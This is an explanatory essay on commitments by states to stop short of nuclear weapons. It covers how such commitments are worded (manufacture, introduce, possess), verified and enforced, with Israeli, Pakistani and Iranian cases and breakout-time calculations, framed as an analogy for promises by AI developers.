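# Commitments to stop short of a weapon: how they are worded, verified and enforced, and whether they can bind AI developers

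## What it means to hold a capability short of a weapon

A stop-short commitment is a promise to keep a capability below a stated point of completion or use. The longest record of such promises concerns nuclear weapons. More than thirty states have explored acquiring them, and most ended up without any, often after promising other governments that they would go no further. Unlike a state that disarms by giving up existing weapons, a state that stops short keeps much of what it would need to build one, including the plants, material and expertise. Other governments therefore have to rely on a decision that its leaders could reverse. A company that trains a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) model but keeps it from the public asks outsiders to rely on a similar decision.

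### The material, and the work that comes after it

Every nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The most common kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium (Friess, Kütt and colleagues, *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*).

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain a nuclear chain reaction. About seven atoms in every thousand are uranium-235, which can, and enrichment raises that share. Most modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, fast-turning cylinders in which the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them and pass the gas from one to the next. Power stations mostly use uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more,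 and bomb designers want roughly 90 per cent.

Any enrichment plant could in theory make highly enriched uranium, according to *What are fissile materials?*, a primer from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, although not every country with a plant has done so. The early stages of enrichment also take the most work. If a plant starts with a thousand atoms of mined uranium and loses none of the seven that are uranium-235, it must remove about 860 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 5 per cent uranium-235, but only about 130 more to reach 90 per cent. Real plants do lose some uranium-235, so the true ratio is less lopsided, but a state that has made reactor fuel has still done most of the work of enriching that uranium to 90 per cent.

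Plutonium forms when uranium in a running reactor absorbs neutrons, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains, so every ordinary power reactor makes some. It stays in the used fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium. The operator can then mix the plutonium into fresh fuel, but a weapons laboratory could also put it into a bomb.

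The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that inspects nuclear programmes, plans its work around the "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The uranium figure counts only the uranium-235, so one significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium at 60 per cent enrichment. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that the term means the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a device, not the least a bomb can contain, as people often assume. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER) puts the highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb at about 15 to 20 kg.

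Neither material is yet a weapon. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, break the capability of a state close to the bomb into five attributes:

1. Fissile material for the core.
2. Weaponization and system integration: the design and manufacture of a warhead that sets off the chain reaction on demand and, ideally, at no other time.
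3. A delivery vehicle that can carry the warhead to its target and survive the trip.
4. Militarization, which covers command and control, doctrine, training, security and everything else that lets an army keep and use such a thing.
5. Policy and strategy: a plan for moving quickly to production, and for holding back in the meantime while getting some political use out of the position.

A state need not pursue all five at once or develop them to the same level. Outsiders mostly watch the material, because producing it is the hardest step to avoid and the easiest to measure. The IAEA's routine authority likewise covers nuclear material and associated activities. No international body has a standing mandate to check the warhead work, the missiles or the military planning, so inspectors ordinarily cannot see much of what a promise not to build a weapon covers.

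### Latency, hedging and the threshold

"Latency" and "hedging" differ in purpose, though writers on proliferation use the terms almost interchangeably. In Levite and Dalton's usage, nuclear latency is capacity relevant to weapons that arises from a civil or other programme without any plan to create a weapons option. A state engages in nuclear hedging when it deliberately builds that option but chooses, for now, not to exercise it. The nuclear threshold is the most advanced form of hedging, at which the state could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Levite and Dalton place these positions on a scale and warn that all their time estimates are rough.

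| Position | What the state has | Approximate time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity with no weapons orientation | More than two years |
| Hedging | A deliberate option that it can still reverse | More than six months |
| Threshold | A programme for fissile material, basic weaponization and delivery | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Manufactured components and an improvised means of delivery | Weeks |
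| Weapons almost ready | Cores and explosive packages, stored apart | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on delivery vehicles | None |

Before Israel and the United States bombed its facilities in June 2025, Iran was the clearest case of a threshold state. It was the only state without nuclear weapons enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and it had accumulated several significant quantities of it, for which Levite and Dalton see no plausible civil use. In a television interview in February 2024, Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared Iran's position to making the parts of a car. He said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose.

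Pakistan in the early 1990s had gone further. It had reportedly begun to manufacture weapons but kept the cores, warheads and delivery vehicles in separate places, which people called being a screwdriver's turn away from a bomb. Levite and Dalton give the time needed for assembly as weeks in their diagram but hours or days in their text. Either way, they regard a state with finished cores and components as arguably past the threshold, even if it has not assembled a bomb.

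Japan is hard to place on the scale because the scale combines how close a state is to a weapon with what it intends. Japan has reprocessed plutonium since the 1970s and could probably develop weapons within months, which would place it with the hedgers or even at the threshold. But there is little public evidence of any active plan for a weapons option, so its intent would place it under latency, which the scale associates with a timeline of more than two years.

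A state's desire for a weapon is hard to observe, so analysts have looked for an act that would mark the move from capability to weapon. A test explosion is a poor marker. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not start producing a stockpile of weapon components until the 1980s or early 1990s. South Africa had a test site nearly ready in 1977, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium, and despite the Soviet and American pressure that followed, it secretly went on to build a handful of weapons. The usual alternative is to measure capability by breakout time, the time a state would need to produce one significant quantity of weapons-usable material after deciding to break its promise. This is more useful, but estimates of a state's overall progress still depend on who makes them. Iraqi scientists seem to have promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically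 possible, and foreign analysts tend to judge a programme by how their own countries developed weapons decades earlier.

Ford (2024), a former US nonproliferation official, treats latency as the normal condition of the nuclear age in his talk *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*. Almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a weapon if it wanted to badly enough, and nobody can erase the knowledge. He cites the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an early American plan for international control of atomic energy. The report accepted that no guard force could protect a nuclear plant from the country it stood in. It relied instead on other nations having similar plants, so that a country that seized one would gain no lasting advantage. Ford concludes that governments have to deter the building of weapons because they cannot make it technically impossible. If he is right on this narrow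 point, as seems very likely, a commitment to stop short of a weapon always depends on a country's choices, because it can never fully remove the country's ability to build one.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The most widely shared commitment of this kind is in the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Under Article II, every other member undertakes "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices.

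Three other articles affect how strong that promise is. Article III requires the same states to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, which means the IAEA accounts for, monitors and inspects it. Article IV preserves an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, consistent with the promise in Article II. Article X lets any member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the other members and the UN Security Council what those events are.

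A state can come close to building a weapon without breaking these terms. The treaty does not define "manufacture" or limit how much enriched uranium or plutonium a member may hold, provided that inspectors can account for it. Levite and Dalton, citing a 1980 history of the negotiations, write that the negotiators knew a member could acquire a threshold capability while complying. States that were thinking about weapons would renounce them only if they could keep an option for an extreme emergency, which required both a right to leave and a civil programme that they could redirect after leaving, so a stricter treaty might have had far fewer members.

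The bargain rested on the assumptions that producing weapons-grade material would remain difficult and hard to hide, that states without weapons would mostly refrain from stockpiling it under a peaceful or military pretext, and that only the established nuclear powers would use it outside safeguards for purposes like submarine fuel. Those assumptions no longer hold as well. Centrifuges have made enrichment cheaper and much easier to conceal, and Brazil's navy runs an enrichment plant intended to supply both civil reactors and a nuclear-powered submarine.

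Ford disputes the part of this reading under which Article IV gives every country a right to enrich uranium. He says Iran and its defenders promoted that interpretation and other governments were too slow to resist it. The article refers to nuclear energy in general and doesn't mention enrichment, but it doesn't exclude it either. Levite and Dalton think a ban on threshold status is politically, legally and technically unachievable. Any tighter limit has to come from another commitment.

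India, Israel and Pakistan, which are among the states that matter most, never joined the treaty. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA applies safeguards there only to specified items, so the agency's findings cover particular material and facilities but not the rest of each country's nuclear programme.

### Other forms of the promise, and what each side gets

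Besides the treaty duty, governments have committed to stop short of a weapon in at least four ways. One is a negotiated cap, such as the numerical limits on enrichment that Iran accepted in the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in return for relief from sanctions. A second is a private pledge to an ally, such as Israel's assurance to the United States in the 1960s that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. A third is mutual inspection. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals with unsafeguarded enrichment programmes, created a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. A fourth is a national policy, such as Japan's three non-nuclear principles, under which it will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. A government can revise such a policy without another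 country's agreement, and Japan's is now reviewing the principles.

A state that is close to having a weapon can gain by promising to stop there, because other states may offer it benefits in return. Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and obtained civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit American commitment to protect it. Italy let Washington notice its joint weapons work with France and Germany, and eventually got a part in NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements. Levite and Dalton doubt that anyone would offer such benefits without a credible commitment to hold back. A threshold state can also warn an enemy that it would build a weapon if attacked, but the warning deters only if the enemy believes that the state will not build one otherwise. Stopping short of a weapon also lets leaders satisfy both hawks and doves at home while putting off a choice between them.

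The other side gains time and a neighbour or ally without a bomb. Stopping short may also keep other states from building weapons, since Saudi leaders have said they would match an Iranian one. The drawback is that rewarding a state for stopping just short of a weapon may encourage others to develop the same capability. Governments also apply different standards to different countries. In 1988 the United States consented to Japan's enrichment and reprocessing, but it has not given South Korea equivalent permission. Ford defends treating countries differently. He thinks Germany's share in a uranium enrichment consortium worries nobody, and that Japan's latency may even be useful if it makes China more cautious. This position is coherent for an American strategist, but harder to write into a rule that Iran or South Korea would accept.

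### Why states have stopped

Levite and Dalton list nine states with nuclear weapons (counting Israel, which has never declared any), four that gave them up and 21 that explored them and have none. Three of the four, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, had inherited Soviet warheads and returned them to Russia. That leaves 31 states that considered a weapon of their own, and ten of them built one. The other 21 should not all be counted as promises kept, because the list puts Norway and Switzerland beside Iraq, which outside force stopped. The list also does not show how close each state came to building a weapon.

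The explanations offered for restraint overlap, and none can be conclusively proven. Protection by a great power, pressure from it, or both persuaded several states to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Australia all received some form of American defence commitment, but where a guarantee came with a threat, it is hard to tell which one worked. South Korea's leaders faced both in the 1970s, when Washington threatened to withdraw its protection if they continued their weapons effort.

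Some leaders may not have wanted to stay at the threshold, because staying there takes money and skilled people and attracts hostile attention. A government in that position may prefer either to retreat or to go on to a weapon, as Pakistan did in 1998 and North Korea did in the mid-2000s. Domestic opposition also mattered, most visibly in Japan, where people may have feared, among other things, that a programme large enough to reach the threshold would be politically impossible to stop there.

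Much of this depends on conditions that are now changing. Several allies see American guarantees as less dependable than before. Poland's president has called for a security strategy based on nuclear potential, many South Korean politicians openly want latency as a route to weapons, and in June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law. Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a weapon left them open to the attacks of 2025 and 2026, while North Korea, which went on to build weapons, has not faced a similar war.

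Commitments to stop short of a weapon require much the same work whatever their form. The parties must define what the state will not do, and often set a numerical limit on how close it may come. Someone must count the material and equipment the state declares and look for anything it has left out. The parties also need a way to raise doubts, and someone must judge, early enough for the answer to be useful, whether the state has kept its commitment. Anyone who wants to rely on an AI developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model faces each of these tasks too, although there is no nuclear material to measure.

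## Wording the promise: manufacture, possess, introduce

How far others can check a government's promise to stop short of a weapon depends largely on the verb it uses. Members of the NPT without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture" them. Israel told the United States that it would not "introduce" them into the Middle East, and the US Congress made aid to Pakistan depend on whether Pakistan "possessed" one. American officials knew that each word left room for a weapons programme to advance.

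### "Manufacture" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaty's negotiators argued about "manufacture" at length without defining it. The usual guide is testimony that William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1968. Foster thought a complete definition impossible and offered a test of purpose instead. Facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive device would tend to show a violation. His two examples, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) repeats, were building an experimental or prototype device and making components that could have no other use. Safeguards on an activity would help allay suspicion but would not settle whether it complied.

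The other half of Foster's testimony is less well known. The physicist James Acton found it in Mohamed Shaker's history of the treaty and printed it in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008). In it, Foster listed activities that the United States would not regard as violations in themselves. A member could enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material in connection with a peaceful programme, provided both were under safeguards. It could develop plutonium-fuelled power reactors and fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. It could even study the properties of metallic plutonium, the form normally used in bomb cores.

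Foster's testimony therefore places the line late in the process of making a weapon. A state could comply while holding tonnes of plutonium under inspection, but it would break the treaty by making a single component that has no use outside a bomb. Any enrichment and stockpiling must still be part of a peaceful programme, even if inspectors have accounted for all the material.

This was one government explaining a treaty to its own legislature, and Acton concedes that an extra paragraph of Senate testimony hardly settles a point of international law. But he cites the arms control scholar Josef Goldblat, who says nobody has challenged the criteria. The testimony counts against Ford's complaint that Iran and its defenders promoted a right to enrich, although a state doesn't necessarily have a right to do something just because no rule forbids it.

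Acton objects that nobody can determine peaceful intent in practice. An inspector can weigh uranium and check a seal, but a centrifuge looks the same whatever its owner plans to do with the uranium it enriches, and those plans may change with the next government.

Foster's examples supply part of an answer, because some objects have no civil use and whoever finds one need not ask what it was for. Such objects are hard to find because the work may be done in a military workshop where the IAEA has no routine access. Much of what goes into a warhead also has conventional uses. When the IAEA pressed Iran in 2008 about evidence of possible weapons work, Iran denied any such work and objected that an answer would expose sensitive information about its conventional forces and missiles. The agency proposed ways for Iran to show that the activities were not nuclear while protecting that information,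 but Iran did not provide what the agency asked for.

The rest of the answer has to be inferred from a state's conduct. In 2005 the US State Department concluded that Iran had violated Article II. It cited the breadth of the programme, nearly twenty years of secrecy, duplicate procurement channels, repeated failures to report to the IAEA and the lack of a reasonable economic justification. The Congressional Research Service notes that this argument appears to treat a state's apparent intentions as evidence of a violation. The method is reasonable enough, since courts routinely infer intent from conduct. But governments that trust Iran to different degrees will interpret the same facts differently, and the treaty has no mechanism for deciding between them.

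The IAEA's 2015 assessment was more guarded. It found that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisational structure suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive device. This falls short of a finding of manufacture, and the Congressional Research Service still says it is unclear whether Iran has violated the treaty.

A treaty can cover earlier work by using a broader verb. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, bans its members from developing nuclear weapons as well as making them. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons*, "develop" covers research, computer modelling, tests of key components and experiments that simulate parts of a nuclear explosion without an uncontrolled chain reaction. But producing fissile material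 counts only if the state intends to use it in weapons, and a guidance system that would work equally well in a conventional missile counts only if its makers intend it for a nuclear one. Early work more often has an innocent explanation, so a ban on development raises the question of intent more often than a ban on manufacture alone.

Defining a weapon by its purpose caused a different problem in Latin America. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, defines a weapon partly by whether a device has characteristics suited to warlike use. Article 18 allows members to carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, even with devices similar to those in weapons, if they respect the treaty's other terms. Engineers at the time hoped to use such explosions for excavation. Argentina and Brazil took the article to mean that they could develop the devices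 themselves. The United States and others replied that nobody could do so without also acquiring a weapon, because a device that could excavate a harbour could also be used to destroy a city.

The NPT avoids this argument because Article II also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose. India, which had not joined the treaty, called its 1974 explosion peaceful. Argentina and Brazil gave up their claim to peaceful explosions in their 1991 agreement on mutual inspection, which recognises no technical distinction between peaceful and military devices. Purpose can therefore decide whether an enrichment plant complies with the NPT, but a peaceful purpose does not make a nuclear explosive compliant.

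### "Introduce": Israel, 1968 to 1970

Israel had given its non-introduction pledge repeatedly since 1965. In November 1968, during talks on the sale of American F-4 Phantom jets, Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, and Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli ambassador, disagreed about what "introduce" meant, according to declassified records edited by Burr and Cohen (2014). Rabin said, as his personal view, that a country introduced nuclear weapons when it tested one or officially acknowledged having one. Warnke said that possessing all the physical components was enough. President Johnson had told Warnke to back off on the issue, and in the letters that completed the sale each government reserved its own interpretation.

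Their readings required very different checks. Almost anyone could tell whether Israel was keeping Rabin's version of the promise, because foreign instruments would probably detect a test and newspapers would report an announcement. That version also put no limit on what Israel built in secret. Warnke's did, but checking it would have meant searching Israeli facilities for components, and American visitors to the Dimona reactor had no authority to search thoroughly.

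The American letter defined introduction slightly differently from Warnke. It counted "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" by a Middle Eastern power as introduction, according to a file released with Elliot Richardson's 1969 memorandum *Israel's Nuclear Program*. Washington also kept the option of cancelling the aircraft if Israel acted inconsistently with its pledge. A complete set of unassembled parts would meet Warnke's spoken definition but might not meet the written one. American officials soon came to believe that Israel was reaching that position, with all the components ready and only final assembly and testing left, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006).

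In February 1969 Warnke urged the new Nixon administration to agree with Israel on what its promise meant and to apply heavy pressure. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered a study in April. The State and Defense departments both wanted Israel to sign the NPT and promise not to produce nuclear weapons. Defense officials favoured threatening to withhold conventional arms, and put the chance of avoiding a public confrontation at about 75 per cent. The State Department preferred to begin with persuasion because it feared that such a threat would push Israel faster towards nuclear weapons and use up influence that Washington needed for a peace settlement with the Arab states.

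State also suggested a way to make the NPT easier for Israel to sign. Washington would tacitly accept that Israel was within the treaty's terms as long as it did not complete the manufacture of a nuclear explosive device. The two governments would work out in detail what not producing weapons meant, distinguishing between keeping the option to manufacture them and exercising it. But Foster had told the Senate the year before that making a component usable only in a nuclear explosive device would count as manufacture. State's officials may have had an earlier stage of work in mind, but on its face their offer was more lenient than Foster's reading.

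Kissinger was less sure that the definition mattered. In a July draft memorandum for Nixon, he hoped Israel would agree to define introduction as physical possession, but recognised that perhaps nothing could stop the programme. He thought secrecy might be enough for American purposes, since "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". If the aim was to keep an Israeli bomb from becoming an established international fact, Rabin's definition served it well.

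On 29 July 1969 Richardson, the acting secretary of state, and David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, asked Rabin what Israel had concluded about the NPT. They also asked for assurances that "not introducing" nuclear weapons meant not possessing them, and that Israel would not produce or deploy its Jericho missile. Nixon had already declined to use the Phantoms as leverage.

Rabin gave Richardson his government's answers on 15 October. The NPT would have to wait for a new government after the Israeli elections, and Israel would not deploy missiles operationally for at least three years. Israel took "introduction" to mean "transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country".

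Rabin remarked that this wording followed the NPT. Richardson correctly told Nixon that it did not directly answer the request. The treaty reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had exploded a device before 1967, so on a literal reading Israel could never become one, whatever it built. Kissinger was more favourable, arguing that the administration could now say for the record that Israel had promised to remain a non-nuclear state as the NPT defines one, which came close to a private acceptance of the treaty's main obligation. It would also give the White House a reason to stop pressing Israel.

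By then Nixon had met Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, alone on 26 September. Neither country's national archives appear to hold a record of what they agreed. Later documents suggest that Meir promised no test, no declaration and no visibility, and the White House dropped the pressure afterwards. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona.

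In practice, Rabin's definition had prevailed. The National Security Archive dates Israel's first device to 1967 or earlier. If that is correct, Israel had already broken its promise by Warnke's definition when he proposed it, but not by Rabin's.

### "Possess": Pakistan, 1982 to 1990

American demands on Pakistan were more specific. President Reagan presented them to Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, in December 1982, and American officials gave them to the foreign minister in writing in May 1984. The United States would have to end security assistance if Pakistan assembled or tested a nuclear device, passed on the technology for one, broke international safeguards or reprocessed fuel outside them. These "red lines" did not mention uranium enrichment, which by 1984 worried American officials most.

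That summer Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above the reactor-fuel level of 5 per cent. He had not put this in writing, and a Pakistani paper sent around the same time omitted it. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) follows the argument in Washington over how to hold him to this limit. Officials had several draft warnings, ranging from a statement that higher enrichment would have "the gravest impact" to an explicit promise to terminate aid. Kenneth Adelman, by then director of ACDA, wanted the explicit version. He warned that vaguer language might lead Zia to expect continued aid even if he began, in effect, to stockpile weapons.

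In his letter of September 1984, Reagan told Zia that enrichment above 5 per cent would have the same significance as unsafeguarded reprocessing, and the same implications for the security relationship, but he did not spell out a cut-off. Zia replied in November that Pakistan had no intention of making or exploding a nuclear device and that its enrichment plants were not for producing "highly enriched weapons grade uranium", but he did not mention the 5 per cent limit. Since weapons-grade usually means about 90 per cent, his written assurance arguably allowed most of the enrichment that his spoken one had ruled out. A White House staff paper later that month carelessly gave the limit as 3 per cent.

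In a June 1986 memorandum to the national security adviser, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance*, Adelman wrote that Zia had broken the 5 per cent pledge. American officials had confronted Zia with the evidence in April and he had denied producing highly enriched uranium, but production continued. Adelman believed that Pakistan now had enough for one or more nuclear devices.

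Because Pakistan had promised not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent, Adelman could identify a breach from the enrichment level alone, without proving what Pakistan wanted the uranium for. But Washington still had no response it was willing to use. Pakistan was the channel for American aid to the Afghan fighters resisting the Soviet occupation, and Adelman did not want to end aid to Pakistan. He proposed holding up military sales during a review that would finish by 30 September, and expected Zia to stop if he had to choose between enrichment and aid. He also conceded that Washington might eventually have to accept the enrichment.

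Congress had meanwhile chosen a different test. Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, aid could continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would. The amendment did not define "possess", but the executive branch's working definition covered both a fully assembled device and a full set of elements that Pakistan could quickly assemble into one. Adelman wrote that, under this definition, it was not clear what basis his agency would have for a convincing certification.

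Reagan nevertheless certified in 1986, 1987 and 1988, and George H. W. Bush did so in 1989. A president who wanted aid to continue could treat an unassembled device as no device. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and military aid and most new economic aid stopped. Pakistan's programme had advanced by then, but the United States also needed Pakistan less after Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. The timing alone does not show which mattered more.

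### Capability and activity

American officials dealing with both Israel and Pakistan counted a complete set of parts as possession of a weapon. This makes possession a capability-based line, which a state crosses when it becomes able to do something within a given time. The broader definition is sensible because a state could otherwise evade its promise by keeping the core in one building and the explosives in another. But to apply it, an observer has to know which parts exist, whether they work and how fast technicians could put them together. The definition Adelman quoted did not specify how long "a short period of time" was, so it could mean an afternoon or several weeks.

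An activity-based line forbids particular acts instead. Section T of the first annex to the JCPOA, the 2015 agreement with Iran, is a detailed example. Iran undertook not to design, develop, acquire or use any of the following:

- Computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices.
- Multi-point detonation systems suitable for a nuclear explosive. These fire a shell of explosive at many points at once, so that it squeezes the core evenly.
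- Diagnostic systems suitable for developing one, such as the very fast cameras and flash X-ray machines that record how an explosive charge behaves.
- Neutron sources driven by explosives, which can start the chain reaction at the right moment.

The list resembles the work the IAEA had been asking Iran about. In May 2014, for instance, Iran agreed to provide information on alleged research into high explosives and on studies that modelled how neutrons move through compressed material.

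Purpose still mattered under Section T. Laboratories and arms manufacturers also use precise detonators and high-speed cameras for conventional work, so Iran could have such equipment if the Joint Commission of parties to the agreement approved it for a non-nuclear purpose and it remained open to monitoring. Under the NPT, a government that suspects dual-use work has to argue that its purpose was a bomb. Section T put the burden of explanation on Iran by requiring it to ask first, so using a detonation system suitable for a bomb without approval would have been a breach whatever Iran said it was for.

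Compliance with the list was hard to verify. Modelling needs only a computer and a few specialists, and leaves little for inspectors to see. Section T contained no inspection procedure of its own, and Russia disputed that the IAEA had a mandate to verify it. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, asked the parties for clarification. The Congressional Research Service now describes the whole agreement as effectively no longer in force.

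Any list of forbidden activities will also be incomplete, so a state can use a method outside it without breaking its promise. Even after a state gives up a forbidden activity, its engineers keep what they learned from it. A list is still probably the best wording available for warhead design, where there may be no nuclear material to weigh, because one clear observation can establish a breach. Numerical limits work better for the material itself, so the JCPOA combined Section T with caps on enrichment.

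The kind of promise determines what an inspector could observe, given access to the right place:

| Promise about | Examples | What an inspector could observe | What stays open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Manufacture" on Foster's test | Prototypes, parts with no other use, signs of concealment | Why a state runs a plant that also has a civil use |
| Possession | Warnke's reading of "introduce"; the Pressler Amendment | A device or its components, if the inspector finds where the state keeps them | Whether unassembled parts count, and how quickly anyone could assemble them |
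| Activity | Section T; Rabin's reading of "introduce" | Tests and announcements, even from abroad; specialised equipment on site; little or nothing of computer modelling | Whether equipment is suitable for a weapon, and who may check |
| Quantity or level | Zia's 5 per cent pledge; the JCPOA's caps | The amount and enrichment of material at a known plant | Whether the state has more material elsewhere |

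## Setting a numerical limit and calculating breakout time

A cap on quantity or enrichment level gives inspectors something to measure, but negotiators first have to choose the number. In the JCPOA talks, the American side started with a target breakout time. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), by a former coordinator at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, says the negotiators were told to lengthen Iran's breakout time from weeks to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. They then looked for a combination of limits on uranium and centrifuges that would meet that target.

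The year had to be long enough to detect a breach and respond to it. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated how long detection would take in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet from March 2015. If Iran broke the limits openly, the agency would notice within about two weeks and its board could act a week or two later. If Iran hid the breach, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse, and a second round would take another month. He thought governments would then have only three or four months left to act.

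### Separative work

Breakout estimates depend on separative work, which measures the effort of enrichment. An enrichment plant divides its incoming uranium, the feed, into a product with more uranium-235 and a residue with less, called the tails. How far a centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 depends on the gas inside it, so that increase is a poor way to rate the machine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* gives the example of a centrifuge filled with a single pure isotope, which enriches nothing although it runs exactly as it would with a mixture.

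The physicist Paul Dirac found a way round this in 1941. He assigned every batch of gas a value, which depends on its mass and on how far the isotopes in it are already separated. Separative work is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in. In the standard formula, which SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* sets out,

W = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

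V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The result is in separative work units (SWU), which are not units of energy. V is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the uranium approaches purity in either one, so a plant also does separative work when it strips uranium-235 from the tails.

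Since no uranium disappears, the amount of feed follows from the other figures: F = P × (p − t) / (f − t). The operator chooses the tails level. A lower tails level extracts more uranium-235 from each kilogram of feed but requires more separative work.

### From natural uranium and from 60 per cent

One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment. Suppose a plant makes it from natural uranium at 0.7 per cent and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. It needs about 6,229 kg of feed and discards about 6,201 kg. The values of V for the product, tails and feed are 1.758, 5.771 and 4.885, so the separative work is

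27.8 × 1.758 + 6,201 × 5.771 − 6,229 × 4.885 ≈ 5,400 SWU.

Published estimates are slightly lower than 5,400 SWU. Heinonen gives about 5,000. The physicist John Holdren gives 202 SWU per kilogram at 93 per cent (*On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, 2026), or about 5,050 for 25 kg of the enriched metal. His total is lower mostly because 25 kg of metal at 93 per cent holds a little less uranium-235 than a significant quantity. Raising the tails to 0.4 per cent would also reduce the work for a significant quantity, to about 4,800 SWU, but would take a third more feed. About 5,000 SWU is a fair round number.

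Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, had been delivering between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. The 5,060 machines that the JCPOA allowed to enrich uranium would need about a year to deliver 5,000 SWU at the higher rate and nearly 16 months at the lower one. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also gives one year for 5,060 machines.

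If the feed is already at 60 per cent and the tails are still 0.3 per cent, the plant needs only about 42 kg of feed and 126 SWU, which falls within Holdren's range of 110 to 140 SWU per weapon. A state in a hurry could reduce the work to about 62 SWU by leaving the tails at 20 per cent and setting them aside, but it would then need about 49 kg of feed. The often quoted figure of roughly 60 SWU comes from this second calculation, which assumes that the state has material to spare.

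The table applies the formula to four kinds of feed, with 0.3 per cent tails throughout. The times are for 5,060 centrifuges, each doing 1 SWU a year, and leave out the weeks technicians might need to rearrange them.

| Enrichment of the feed | Uranium needed as feed | Separative work still to do | Share of the work already done | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6,229 kg | 5,400 SWU | None | 13 months |
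| 3.67% | 739 kg | 1,920 SWU | 65% | 4.5 months |
| 20% | 126 kg | 510 SWU | 91% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 98% | 9 days |

Enriching uranium from 60 per cent to weapons grade also takes far fewer centrifuges. Holdren calculates that if 1 per cent of the 20,000 or more centrifuges Iran had before June 2025 survived, they could supply at least 1,000 SWU a year. At that rate, 126 SWU would take between six and seven weeks.

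The same arithmetic explains the figure of ten bombs that appears in most news reports about Iran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, a stock that inspectors have been unable to verify since. Sixty per cent of 440.9 kg is 264.5 kg of uranium-235, and dividing by 25 kg gives 10.6 significant quantities. An Associated Press report on NDTV, *UN Watchdog Unable To Verify Iran's Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stock In Months*, refers to as many as ten bombs.

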